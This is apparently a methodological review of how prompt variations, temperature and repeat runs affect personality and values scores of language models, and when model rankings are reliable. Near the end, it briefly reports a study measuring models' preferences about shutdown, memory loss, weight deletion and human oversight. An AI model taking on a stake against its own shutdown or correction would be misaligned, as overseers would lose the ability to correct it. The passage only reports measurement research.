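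They report the spread as a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was 9.3% for the questionnaire, which they call moderate sensitivity to the prompt. For a value with an average rating of 4, that is a standard deviation of about 0.37 points. This figure is at the trait level because each value's score averages several items.

The same models also chose between four courses of action in everyday dilemmas. The coefficient was only 2.5% on this task, and the researchers conclude that decisions are highly stable across prompts. Some of this stability comes from averaging. The questionnaire has about four items per value, whereas each value appears among the options in about 6,000 of the decision task's 15,000 questions. Independent changes in single answers almost completely cancel out when averaged over that many questions. The result shows that a model's overall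 pattern of choices is stable, but any one decision could still depend on the prompt.

There is less evidence for models released in 2026. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven questionnaires to nine models under two prompts with matching content. The scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini changed relatively little. Other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2, showed larger changes or changes that differed between English and Chinese. The researchers used normalised differences, so these results do not translate directly into points on one answer scale.

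They also ran the two prompts about two months apart, in April and June 2026, and warn that changes to the deployed models may explain part of the difference. Such drift was small in one older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. When Huang's group tested it every two weeks for about four months in 2023 and early 2024, no average trait score moved more than 0.17 points from its overall mean.

Missing answers may also make scores change between prompts. Under their main prompt, Shao and colleagues got no valid answer to 13% of items after up to five attempts. The rate ranged from 2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2. They calculated each trait score from the items the model did answer, so a new prompt can change the score by changing which items the model answers.

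Low variation between repeat runs does not show that scores will stay the same when the prompt changes. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked models about habits such as adding disclaimers, 30 times per item at a temperature of 1. The scores were almost the same from run to run, with correlations of at least 0.965. But when he measured the same tendencies with short scenarios instead of direct statements, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the statements (an average correlation of −0.067). This is a severe test, because replacing statements with scenarios is a much bigger change than rewording an instruction.

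Personality scores can also come from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, rather than from its written answers. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares these scores with questionnaire scores. In three models, rewriting the prompts changed the questionnaire scores markedly and the activation-based scores much less. The activation-based method is therefore more repeatable, but this does not show that it measures personality better.

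### Why the verdicts differ

The researchers disagree partly because they use different standards. Huang's group compared one model's spread across prompts with the differences between people. By that standard, a spread of 0.7 means changing the prompt alters the score about as much as replacing one person with another, which is far too much for a measurement of a single respondent. A stricter standard is how much one person's score would vary between equivalent versions of a test. Psychologists estimate this as the standard deviation between people multiplied by √(1 − reliability). With a standard deviation of 0.7 and a reliability of 0.85, chosen here as an example, the result is 0.27 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo's spread of about 0.4 is larger than that, so it would fail the stricter standard.

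The critics come closer to requiring perfect stability, since Gupta's group treat any significant difference between prompts as a sign of unreliability. Human answers fail that standard for some changes of wording. The standard is more reasonable for the order of the answer options, because the human studies that Gupta's group cite found that reversing the options did not change personality scores.

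The size of the spread also depends on what the researchers vary, and some parts of the prompt affect scores more than others. Huang's group included ten languages, which few researchers would treat as interchangeable when measuring one model in English. PERSIST's figure of 0.3 reflects item order alone, and varying other things too would probably increase it.

How far scores move also depends on the model. Schwager and colleagues had small open-weight models play personas and found that the answer distribution for a Big Five item differed by 0.5 to 1.05 scale steps on average between two equivalent prompts. This distance is measured per item and between pairs of prompts, so it cannot be compared directly with a trait-level standard deviation. Small models tend to be less stable. The modest changes in GPT-5.4 suggest that some recent models are steadier, but that result comes from only two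 prompts.

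## Which parts of the prompt move the answers most?

Changing the instruction or the format of the answer options usually changes a model's answers more than rewording the items does. Schwager and colleagues found this in most of their 13 small open-weight models, and an experiment with older and mostly larger models had broadly similar results. Temperature also affects the answers, but it needs separate treatment because it controls how randomly a model picks its answer.

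### The distance between two sets of answers

Schwager and colleagues used the probabilities of the five answer labels at the point where the answer should appear, rather than written replies. For a label made of several tokens (words or pieces of words), they multiplied the probabilities of its tokens. In most models, about 10% to 15% of the probability went to tokens that were not answer labels, so they rescaled the five label probabilities to add up to 1. The resulting answer distribution gives the probability of each answer to one item under one prompt.

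This method needs token probabilities, which many commercial models do not offer. For example, users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* report that OpenAI's API returns an error when developers request token probabilities from some GPT-5 models. Researchers also dispute whether these probabilities match the answers a model would write.

Schwager and colleagues compared pairs of answer distributions using the 1-Wasserstein distance, the smallest amount of work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Work is the probability moved multiplied by the number of scale points it travels. On a five-point scale, the researcher computes a running total of each distribution from the lowest answer to the highest, then sums the gaps between the two totals at each point.

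In the invented example below, a model answers one item with number labels and then with letter labels.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with numbers | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Probability with letters | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Running total with numbers | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Running total with letters | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

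The distance is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5 scale points. The average answer also falls by 0.5, from 3.8 to 3.3, because all the probability moves in the same direction. In other cases the distance is larger than the change in the average. A model that always answers 3 has the same average as one that splits its answers evenly between 1 and 5, but the distance between them is 2. A distance of 0.5 therefore means the average answer moved by at most 0.5.

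For each item and persona, the researchers averaged this distance over all pairs of the 625 equivalent prompts. To isolate one component, such as the answer labels, they compared its five variants while keeping the other three components fixed.

### Dividing the variation among the components

A distance measures how far the answers move, but not how much movement is too much. Schwager and colleagues used the personas as their standard. A different persona should change the answers, because it describes a different respondent. Changes to the other four components (the persona's wording, the instruction, the item's wording and the labels) should not, so the researchers call any effect they have an artifact.

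They then calculated how much of the variation each component explains across all 3,125 prompts for an item. The calculation resembles eta squared, but it starts from the distances between distributions:

total variation = sum of squared distances between all pairs of prompts / number of prompts

share explained = (total variation − variation within variants) / total variation

The variation within variants is the sum of the results from applying the same formula to each group of prompts that share a variant. If all prompts with number labels gave one distribution and all prompts with letter labels gave another, there would be no variation within either group, and the labels would explain 100% of the total variation.

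The artifact share of explained variation combines these results:

artifact share = A / (A + P)

Here A is the sum of the shares for the four components that should not matter, and P is the share for the persona. Suppose the persona explains 20% of the variation, the instruction 12%, the labels 10%, the item's wording 4% and the persona's wording 2%. Then A is 28%, and the artifact share is 28 / (28 + 20) = 58%.

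In this example, the persona matters more than any other single component, yet the artifact share is above 50%. The artifact share compares the combined effect of four components with the effect of the persona, so it would be 80% if all five had equal effects. A share above 50% means that the equivalent changes together explain more than the persona does, though each may explain less on its own.

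### Results in 13 small models

The average distance between two equivalent prompts on the Big Five Inventory ranged from 0.50 points in Ministral-3-3B to 1.05 in Qwen3-0.6B. Larger models were steadier in two of the four families. The distance fell from 0.82 to 0.58 between the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, and from 1.05 to 0.58 between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models. In the Ministral and Gemma families, the smallest model had the shortest distance.

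In most models, changing the instructions or answer labels shifted the answers more than either kind of rewording. Qwen models reacted most to the instruction, and Llama models to the labels. Unlike the smaller Qwen models, Qwen3-14B was unusually sensitive to the wording of items.

A failure to follow the answer format can't fully explain these distances. Qwen3-8B put only 0.1% of its probability on tokens other than the labels, but its average distance was still 0.63. Schwager and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may make them so responsive to format that the format's influence on the answer competes with the persona's.

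The persona explained almost none of the variation in the smallest models and more in the larger ones. Even at 14 billion parameters, some Big Five items had an artifact share above 50%, so a comparison of two personas on those items could reflect the prompts more than the personas. Artifact shares were higher on the Short Dark Triad, where the median item's share was between 80% and 100% in most models. At that level, the persona explains less of the variation than the average artifact component does.

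### A model that barely reacts is not necessarily robust

Llama-3.2-1B hardly reacted to some changes in the prompt. The persona also hardly affected its answers, which depended mostly on the answer labels. The most likely explanation is that the model failed to process parts of the prompt. Stability under rewording doesn't show that a model's scores are informative, since a program that always answers "3" would be perfectly stable too.

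A much newer commercial model shows the same kind of insensitivity. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and asked them to answer workplace questionnaires as those people. GPT-5.4-mini rated the item "I don't like changes" 20 times for each of 28 profiles and answered 2 in 552 of the 560 runs. Its average of 1.99 was close to the employees' average of 2.07, but the employees' answers ranged from 1 to 4.

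A small prompt effect is therefore reassuring only if the model's answers also shift with changes that should matter. The artifact share accounts for this, because it rises towards 100% when the persona has almost no effect.

### How much depends on the design

The artifact share depends heavily on the five personas, which contain little information about personality. One is a 28-year-old who enjoys street photography, yoga and mentoring, and sometimes puts off reviewing her finances. More explicit descriptions would probably lower the artifact share, even if the model stayed just as sensitive to labels and instructions. The finding that labels and instructions matter more than rewording depends less on the choice of personas, because the researchers compared their effects while holding the persona fixed.

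That ranking still depends on how much the variants differ. The item paraphrases, which come from the PERSIST study, change only a few words, as when "Is talkative" becomes "Is often chatting". The instructions differ in length, in whether the item comes before or after the options, and in whether the model should guess if unsure. One includes an example about liking to spend time with others, which is close to an extraversion item. The instruction's large effect could come from any of these features, and the design can't separate them.

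Schwager and colleagues also measured each component only by its average effect and left out interactions. Large parts of the variation remained unexplained. They read the probabilities directly, so sampling noise can't be the reason, and combinations of components must account for much of it. So a researcher who finds the least disruptive label set under one instruction can't assume that it will work as well under another.

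All the models were small, and the researchers ran them with reasoning switched off. The study can't show how large the problem is in leading commercial models, or in models that answer as themselves.

### A test with larger models and no personas

*CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. The models rated 120 statements about themselves without playing a persona. The researchers changed one factor at a time, with three variants of each, and kept the temperature at 0 except when testing temperature. They also repeated the unchanged questionnaire three times.

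The table shows averages over the seven models, with each item asked in a separate conversation. The middle column gives the proportion of items that received the same score in all three runs. The last column gives the average difference between two runs, in points on the five-point scale.

| What changed | Same score in all three runs | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 0.07 |
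| Temperature (0.5, 1 and 1.5) | 64% | 0.43 |
| Wording of items | 53% | 0.55 |
| Wording of answer options | 45% | 0.58 |
| Instruction | 35% | 0.76 |
| Order of answer options | 30% | 0.83 |

In all seven models, changing the instruction altered the scores of more items than rewording the items did. In GPT-4-Turbo, 52.5% of items kept the same score when the instruction changed, compared with 54% when the items were reworded. In Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 13% and 47%. This supports the ranking from the small models and extends it to models that answer as themselves.

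The order of the answer options, which Schwager and colleagues did not vary, had the largest effect on average. But one of the three orders was C, B, D, A, E, and few questionnaires would scramble a scale like that. Reversing the options is more ordinary and might have a smaller effect. It is also easy to include, because *QSTN* (2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to language models, can reverse or shuffle the options automatically.

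The ranking changed when the models answered all the items in one conversation and could see their earlier answers. GPT-4-Turbo then gave the same score under all three option orders for 91% of items, up from 45%, but its agreement across instructions fell from 52.5% to 32.5%. Llama 3.3 70B's agreement across instructions rose from 13% to 77%.

Some of the added consistency may come from models copying their earlier answers, which would make them look consistent regardless of the items' content. When Sandhan and colleagues falsified the conversation so that every earlier answer was the neutral option C, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose C for all the remaining items. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it for only 30 to 35 of the 120 items, although they had rarely chosen it before.

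Changing one factor at a time does not test combinations of factors. The ranking of factors also may not hold for other questionnaires, since it differed even among Crainic and colleagues' three election items.

### Why temperature is a different kind of choice

A new wording or label set changes the probabilities that the model assigns to the answers. If the model replies with a single label, temperature leaves its original probabilities alone and changes only how it samples from them. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, give the formula for an answer with original probability p at temperature T:

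new probability ∝ p^(1/T)

The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and one below 1 makes the most likely answer even more likely.

Changing the temperature can also change the average answer on an ordered scale. Suppose a model's probabilities for answers 1 to 5 are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.30. Over many runs, the average answer is 3.80 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2 it falls to 3.46, because the lower answers become more likely. At a temperature of 0 the model always answers 4. A researcher could report any of these averages, although the model's original probabilities are the same in each case.

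Many researchers set the temperature to 0 to get repeatable answers, but this only hides the model's uncertainty. A model that gives answer 4 a probability of 51% and a model that gives it 99% both reply "4" every time. The hidden uncertainty can distort prompt effects in either direction:

- If a new prompt lowers the probability of answer 4 from 51% to 49% and raises that of answer 3 from 49% to 51%, the Wasserstein distance is only 0.02, but the written answer changes by a full point.
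- If a new prompt raises the probability of answer 4 from 51% to 99% at the expense of answer 3, the distance is 0.48, but the written answer stays the same.

The differences in the CAPE table therefore can't be compared directly with the distances in the 13 small models, even though both are in scale points. A temperature of 0 does not guarantee repeatable answers. In the CAPE repeat runs, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the same score three times for only 87% of items, and GPT-4-Turbo for 84%.

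### Does temperature change personality scores?

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, gave a 60-item Big Five questionnaire to six models with about 7 to 13 billion parameters. They told the models to respond as if they were human and used 21 temperatures between 0 and 2. Across the six models together, neuroticism fell as temperature rose (a correlation of −0.59), while extraversion increased (0.50). The other three traits showed no significant relationship with temperature.

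The researchers compare this pattern with human studies that link creativity to high extraversion and low neuroticism, although they don't treat temperature as a psychological trait. A simpler possibility is that high temperatures pulled the answers towards the middle of the scale, which would produce the same pattern if neuroticism started above the midpoint and extraversion below it.

The study's design makes the effect of temperature hard to judge. Each model answered each item only once per temperature, so we can't tell how much the scores vary by chance. Pooling the models could also hide opposite trends in different models. The temperature range also includes settings at which small models may stop answering properly. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), most models gave incoherent replies at a temperature of 2, and at 1.5 the open models broke the answer format so often that more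 than 70% of their replies were unusable. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou themselves report that the variation in answers was fairly stable only up to about 0.5.

Studies of simulated respondents mostly find that temperature has little effect on average answers at ordinary settings. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) reports very similar averages and standard deviations for GPT, Gemini and Grok models at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 1. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) reports no significant change in simulated preferences at a temperature of 0.2.

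Other properties of the answers are more sensitive to temperature, so a stable average does not guarantee stable relationships between scores. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), low temperatures made the simulated answers to several items collapse onto one option, while higher temperatures increased both the variety of answers and the number of invalid replies. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) found that correlations between questionnaires in three open models moved further from the human correlations whenever the temperature rose above the model's default.

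Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's test shows why repeat runs matter when measuring the effect of temperature. They requested six temperatures from 0 to 1.5 on five recent models and scored each set of simulated answers from 0 to 1 for its similarity to human data. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 ran at a fixed temperature regardless, yet their scores varied by 0.12 and 0.08 from run to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, whose temperature did change, varied by 0.03 and 0.10. Only Qwen3.5-397B varied more than both fixed models, by 0.15, and its scores showed no steady trend. Without the two fixed models, the researchers might have mistaken chance variation for an effect of temperature. The test could also have missed a small effect, since it used only 30 simulated respondents per setting.

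According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any temperature setting other than the default. A prompt multiverse for these models can't vary temperature, so researchers have to measure sampling randomness with repeat runs at the default.

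## Is the spread larger than the differences between models?

The spread is often larger than the differences between models when each model gives a single answer to a single prompt. In a values survey of 12 mostly small models, changing the prompt and random sampling moved the answers by more than the typical difference between models in 32% to 42% of cases, depending on how the noise is combined. Averaging over many prompts removes much of this noise, so a ranking of models can be reliable even when the individual scores are not. How quickly the noise shrinks depends on whether a new prompt shifts all the models' answers together or each model's differently.

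### Four sources of variation

Comparing one model's spread with the gap between two models can be misleading, because both models may share part of that spread. Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to study the reliability of human tests, separates the parts. Applied to language models, it treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + shared prompt effect + model-by-prompt interaction + repeat-run noise

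In this section, "prompt" means a complete specification. Suppose models average 3.5 for extraversion over all prompts, and one model scores 3.9 in a single run. The difference of 0.4 could consist of +0.3 because this model generally scores high, −0.2 because the prompt lowers every model's score, +0.1 because it lowers this model's score less than the others', and +0.2 by chance.

A single score can't separate these parts, so a researcher gives several models the same prompts and runs each prompt more than once. Suppose the overall average is 3.5, one model averages 3.6 over all prompts, and all models together average 3.3 under one prompt. That model's expected score under that prompt is 3.6 + 3.3 − 3.5 = 3.4. If its runs under that prompt average 3.7, the extra 0.3 is interaction plus any noise the repeat runs haven't averaged out. The differences between repeat runs show how much noise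 to subtract. Repeating this for all models and prompts gives a variance for each source, called a variance component.

The invented example below uses these variances:

| Source | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Shared prompt effect | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Model-by-prompt interaction | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Repeat-run noise | 0.18 | 0.42 |

Even without repeat-run noise, a typical model's score in this example has a standard deviation of √(0.04 + 0.09) = 0.36 across prompts, compared with 0.30 between models. This doesn't settle whether the ranking is reliable, because the part of the prompt spread that all models share leaves their order unchanged. Only the interaction and the repeat-run noise can change the order, since they affect each model separately. For the simulated voters described earlier, question framing explained more variation on gun control than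 the choice of model did, but that alone doesn't show that framing changed how the models compare.

The shared effect does matter for absolute levels, such as whether a model scores above the midpoint or the human average. Tavakol and Brennan (2013), in *Medical education assessment*, describe the same distinction for student exams. Relative error comes from interactions and affects the students' rank order. Absolute error affects their actual marks and also includes differences that apply to everyone, such as one set of questions being harder than another.

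The shared effect of a prompt also matters when comparing results across papers. If a reader compares one model's extraversion score from one paper with another model's score from a paper that used a different prompt, the shared effect becomes part of the apparent difference between the models.

### How reliable is a ranking?

The variance components show how reliable a ranking would be with any number of prompts and runs:

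reliability of a ranking = M / (M + I/p + R/(p × r))

Here M is the variance between models, I the interaction variance, R the repeat-run variance, p the number of prompts and r the number of runs per prompt. The result is the share of the variance in the models' average scores that comes from lasting differences between them. It is also roughly the correlation two researchers should expect between their results if each used a new set of prompts. For the reliability of absolute scores, the denominator also includes the shared prompt variance divided by p.

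| Invented example | Reliability of ranking | Reliability of absolute scores | Chance of ordering two random models correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one run | 0.25 | 0.23 | 67% |
| One prompt, ten runs | 0.45 | 0.38 | 74% |
| Ten prompts, one run each | 0.77 | 0.74 | 84% |

With one prompt and one run, the reliability of the ranking is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09 + 0.18) = 0.25. Running the same prompt nine more times divides only the repeat-run variance by ten, which raises the reliability to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09 + 0.018) = 0.45. Running ten different prompts once each uses the same number of runs but also divides the interaction variance by ten, so the reliability is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.009 + 0.018) = 0.77. The last column of the table assumes all the effects are normally distributed.

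More runs of a single prompt could not raise the reliability above 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.50, because they don't reduce the interaction variance. The researcher would only measure very precisely how the models compare under that prompt.

Using ten prompts instead of one also makes absolute scores more accurate. With ten runs of one prompt, a model's average has an error of about 0.38 points, so a model that scores 3.9 could easily average 3.5 over all suitable prompts. With ten prompts run once each, the error falls to about 0.18.

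If the researcher runs each prompt only once, they can't separate the interaction from the repeat-run noise. They can still calculate the reliability, which in this case depends only on the sum of the two. But the next study is harder to plan, because they can't tell how much of the noise extra runs of the same prompts would remove.

Reporting a single reliability figure also means assuming that all models are equally noisy. In *Enhancing generalizability theory with mixed‐effects models for heteroscedasticity in psychological measurement*, Rast and Clayson (2026) relax this assumption for human data by letting the residual variance differ between people and conditions. Using brain recordings, they show that a pooled figure can hide real differences in measurement quality. The assumption is clearly wrong for language models, since some give the same answer to nearly every version of a prompt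 and others change theirs often.

### Twelve models on a map of cultural values

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) compared noise with model differences separately for each model and item. They used ten items from the Integrated Values Survey, such as whether most people can be trusted and how proud the respondent is of their nationality. Researchers use these items to place countries on the Inglehart-Welzel Cultural Map. One axis runs from survival to self-expression values, and the other from traditional to secular-rational values. An earlier study had placed five GPT models near English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and Nguyen and Ahmad wanted to know how precise such positions are.

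They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and nine open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They left the items unchanged and wrote 30 system prompts that told the model to answer as a person. The prompts combined ten descriptions of that person, such as "an average human being", "a typical individual" or "a world citizen", with three tones. The standard prompts only introduced the survey question, the friendly ones invited the model to share its honest thoughts, and the combative ones demanded a direct answer.

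For each model and item, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

All three terms are standard deviations. The seed term is calculated over ten repeat runs of one prompt, the prompt term over one answer to each of the 30 prompts, and the culture term over the different models' average answers to the item. Phi3-Mini's ratings of how justifiable homosexuality is, from 1 to 10, had a standard deviation of 1.40 across repeat runs and 1.51 across prompts. The models' averages on this item had a standard deviation of 2.16, so the ratio is (1.40 + 1.51) / 2.16 = 1.35. Nguyen and Ahmad treat any ratio above 1 as a failure because the noise is then larger than the differences between models.

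Refusals left three of the 120 combinations without a ratio. Of the other 117, 49 (42%) were above 1 and 14 were above 2. The median was 0.87. The results varied greatly between models:

| Model | Median ratio | Items above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.00 | 2 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 4 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 6 of 10 |
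| Yi-6B | 1.65 | 9 of 10 |

GPT-4o was much noisier than GPT-4o-mini, although both are from the same family and followed the same procedure. Nguyen and Ahmad suggest that GPT-4o may hedge or rephrase its numeric answers in ways that their program reads as different answers, but they have no direct evidence for this.

They also calculated how far a change of tone moved each model on the map. The largest shift was 2.41 units, for Mistral-7B, which is about the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the standard tone (2.39 units). Qwen2.5-3B never moved by more than 0.11 units.

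Under the standard tone, all ten models that answered enough items to be placed on the map fell in its self-expression half. The data support that general conclusion, but not a precise position for any single model.

### What the ratio gets wrong

Adding the two standard deviations overstates the noise if prompt effects and sampling are independent. In that case their variances add, so the combined standard deviation is √(σ_seed² + σ_prompt²). For Phi3-Mini's answers about homosexuality, this gives 2.06 instead of 2.91, and the ratio falls from 1.35 to 0.95. Nguyen and Ahmad describe their sum as a conservative upper bound on the noise, but a higher noise estimate raises the ratio and so flags more combinations. With the square-root formula and their published standard deviations, about 37 of the 117 combinations exceed 1, or 32% instead of 42%.

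The ratio also describes a single run of one prompt. In the invented example above, it would be about 2.6, or 1.9 with the square-root formula. Both values are far above 1, yet ten prompts run once each would rank those models with a reliability of 0.77. When the ratio is high, one prompt isn't enough to rank the models, but several may be.

A ratio below 1 can still leave a ranking unreliable. Suppose that every model has a ratio of 1 by the square-root formula and that no prompt effects are shared. The noise variance then equals the model variance, so a ranking from one run has a reliability of only 0.50. Reaching 0.80 with one run would require a ratio of 0.5. With ten prompts, a ratio of 1 would give a reliability of 0.91, so the acceptable ratio depends on how many prompts a study uses.

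Another problem is that the prompt term includes effects shared by all models, which don't change their ranking. On the map, for example, both the friendly and the combative tone moved the average model towards self-expression and secular-rational values, the combative tone by 0.51 units on the secular-rational axis. But there must also be a large interaction between model and prompt. When Mistral-7B moved by 2.41 units, Qwen2.5-3B moved by 0.11 at most, so their positions relative to each other changed by at least 2.3 units.

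The prompt term for the commercial models may also contain sampling noise. One passage in the paper gives a temperature of 0 for all the prompt comparisons, but others give the default temperature for the commercial models. If those models ran at the default, random sampling contributes to both terms in the ratio. GPT-4o's answers about whether abortion is justifiable had a standard deviation of 1.03 over ten runs of one prompt and about 0.98 over the 30 prompts, so chance alone could explain the spread over prompts. GPT-4o's median ratio of 1.14 is therefore weak evidence that the model is sensitive to prompts, although it still suggests that a single answer from it is unreliable.

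Claude Sonnet 4.6's API has no seed setting, and Nguyen and Ahmad recorded the model's sampling noise as zero on every item. They treat the model's ratios as lower bounds.

The most extreme ratios are based on few answers. The highest, 5.56, is for AceGPT-7B on abortion. The model gave a usable answer in only five of the ten repeat runs and for only nine of the 30 prompts.

### Why repeating one prompt isn't enough

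Studies with many repeat runs often find that models differ clearly and consistently. Shao and colleagues, whose two-prompt comparison is described above, gave each of nine models the questionnaires five times in English and five times in Chinese. The models differed significantly on 19 of the 20 traits, and repeat profiles of the same model were much more alike than profiles of different models. The researchers then trained classifiers on four of the five runs to identify which model had produced the fifth. Using the item answers, the classifiers were right about 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

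These results rule out repeat-run noise as the main source of the differences, but not an interaction between model and prompt, because all the runs used the same prompt, apart from its language. If that prompt makes one model describe itself as unusually agreeable, the effect recurs in all five runs and looks like a property of the model. In the invented example, a researcher with five runs of one prompt would see a variance of 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 between models and calculate a reliability of 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.036) = 0.83. The reliability of that ranking across different prompts would be only 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09 + 0.036) = 0.42.

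Identifying models across the two languages is a harder test, because changing the language alters the prompt more than a new instruction does. Classifiers trained on English answers identified the correct model for up to 78% of the Chinese profiles, and those trained on Chinese answers did so for up to 73% of the English ones. A model's overall pattern of answers is therefore fairly distinctive. But the classifiers could use all 157 items at once, and a model can be recognisable from that pattern even if its rank on a particular trait changes.

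The separate comparison with a second prompt varied the wording much less. One prompt opened with "You are now completing" and the other with "Please complete the following". Most of the remaining text was identical, including the rules on when to answer "N/A". Small changes between these two prompts therefore tell us little about how the models would compare under a very different instruction.

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, made much larger changes and estimated the variance components directly. The study measured what models prefer among 15 outcomes, such as being shut down, losing memory between conversations or being subject to human oversight, using five question formats that were each run five times. In one format, the model chose between two outcomes. In another, it predicted which it would choose. In two others, it could collect points in exchange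 for a growing penalty, and the study recorded when it stopped. In the last, it stated directly how much of one outcome was worth how much of another.

The main analysis covered five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3. Three others, among them Claude Opus 4.8, gave too many unusable answers. Hung calculated how reliably the study could measure each model's own pattern of preferences across the 15 outcomes:

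| Formats | Runs of each format | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.52 |

The study used five runs and five formats. Projections from its variance components indicate that doubling the formats would help considerably, while doubling the runs would hardly help. This is because the interaction between model and format was large, with 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's changing with the format.

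An ordinary prompt multiverse should give higher reliabilities than these, because a choice between two outcomes differs far more from a points game than one instruction does from another. Similar formats agreed closely in Hung's data. When averaged over models, the results for choosing and for predicting the choice correlated at 0.99, and those of the two points games at 0.86. The correlations between the choice format and the points games were 0.01 and −0.29. The study also standardised the scores within each format, which removed any overall difference in level between the models. Its reliabilities therefore show how an interaction limits a study, but they are not estimates for personality questionnaires.

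### Models differ less when they simulate people

The variance between models also depends on who they are told to answer as. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* uses a neutral prompt, a prompt to answer as a typical human would, and a prompt for the models to answer as themselves, using whatever in their own processing corresponds to the human experience in the question.

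The typical variance between models' answers to an item was 0.87 under the neutral prompt, 0.34 under human simulation and 1.04 when models answered as themselves. Human simulation reduced the variance by about 61% relative to the neutral prompt, which is unsurprising because all the models were describing the same typical person.

Smaller differences between models are harder to detect. If the model variance in the invented example fell by 61% and everything else stayed the same, the reliability with ten prompts would fall from 0.77 to 0.57. With one prompt and one run, it would fall from 0.25 to 0.12. Real noise might shrink too, and the study did not measure how human simulation affects it. Still, smaller differences between models could partly explain why so many of Nguyen and Ahmad's ratios were high. All 30 of their system prompts asked the model to answer as a human, so their results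 may exaggerate the problem for models that answer as themselves.

The 50 models answered each item only once per prompt, at a temperature of 1, so the variances between them include sampling noise. Three items appeared twice with the same prompt. Under neutral prompting, the models gave the same answer both times in 70.5% of cases, and the correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.55. Another 35 items appeared in more than one questionnaire with the same answer scale. Averages over those 35 items had a correlation of 0.915 between the two presentations. A ranking based on many items can therefore be stable even when rankings on the individual items are not.

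Changing the respondent reordered the models even on a score that averaged many items. The score used items on which simulating a human had reduced disagreement, such as statements about curiosity, empathy and picturing a scene with closed eyes, and gave more weight to items with larger reductions. The models' rank order under the neutral prompt correlated at only 0.48 with their order when they answered as themselves. Sampling noise is unlikely to be the main reason, because averaging over many items reduces it. But these items respond strongly to the choice of respondent, so rankings on ordinary trait scores may be more stable.

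### Which rankings can be trusted?

For single items, the evidence supports few rankings of models based on one prompt. In Nguyen and Ahmad's survey, respect for authority was among the more dependable items, with a median ratio of 0.42, but the ratio still exceeded 1 for four of the 12 models. The median was 1.38 for abortion, 1.18 for national priorities and 1.05 for national pride.

A low median can also hide problems. On the homosexuality item, the median was only 0.57, partly because GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B gave the highest possible answer under every prompt. The item therefore can't be used to rank those three against one another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer under 25 of the 29 other prompts. A researcher could still place it below the other three, but the distance would depend on the prompt.

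Social dominance, or approval of some groups having power over others, is among the traits with the best evidence of differences between models. In Shao and colleagues' study, models differed most on dominance and opposition to equality, and the questionnaire that measures them was among the least sensitive to the second prompt. The questionnaire on sadistic impulses was similarly stable, but most models scored near the bottom of its scale, which leaves little room for scores to change between prompts or differ between models. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which covers values such as loyalty and purity, was the most sensitive to the prompt, so ranking models on those values requires more prompts than the study used.

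The preferences that Hung measured varied just as much in reliability. The reliability of the five models' ranking was 0.89 for human oversight, 0.77 for accepting criticism and 0.75 for the properties of a successor model, even across very different formats. It was zero for four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights and the loss of memory between conversations. These figures are rough because they come from only five models, but they show that a single reliability figure for a whole questionnaire can be badly wrong for some of its scales.

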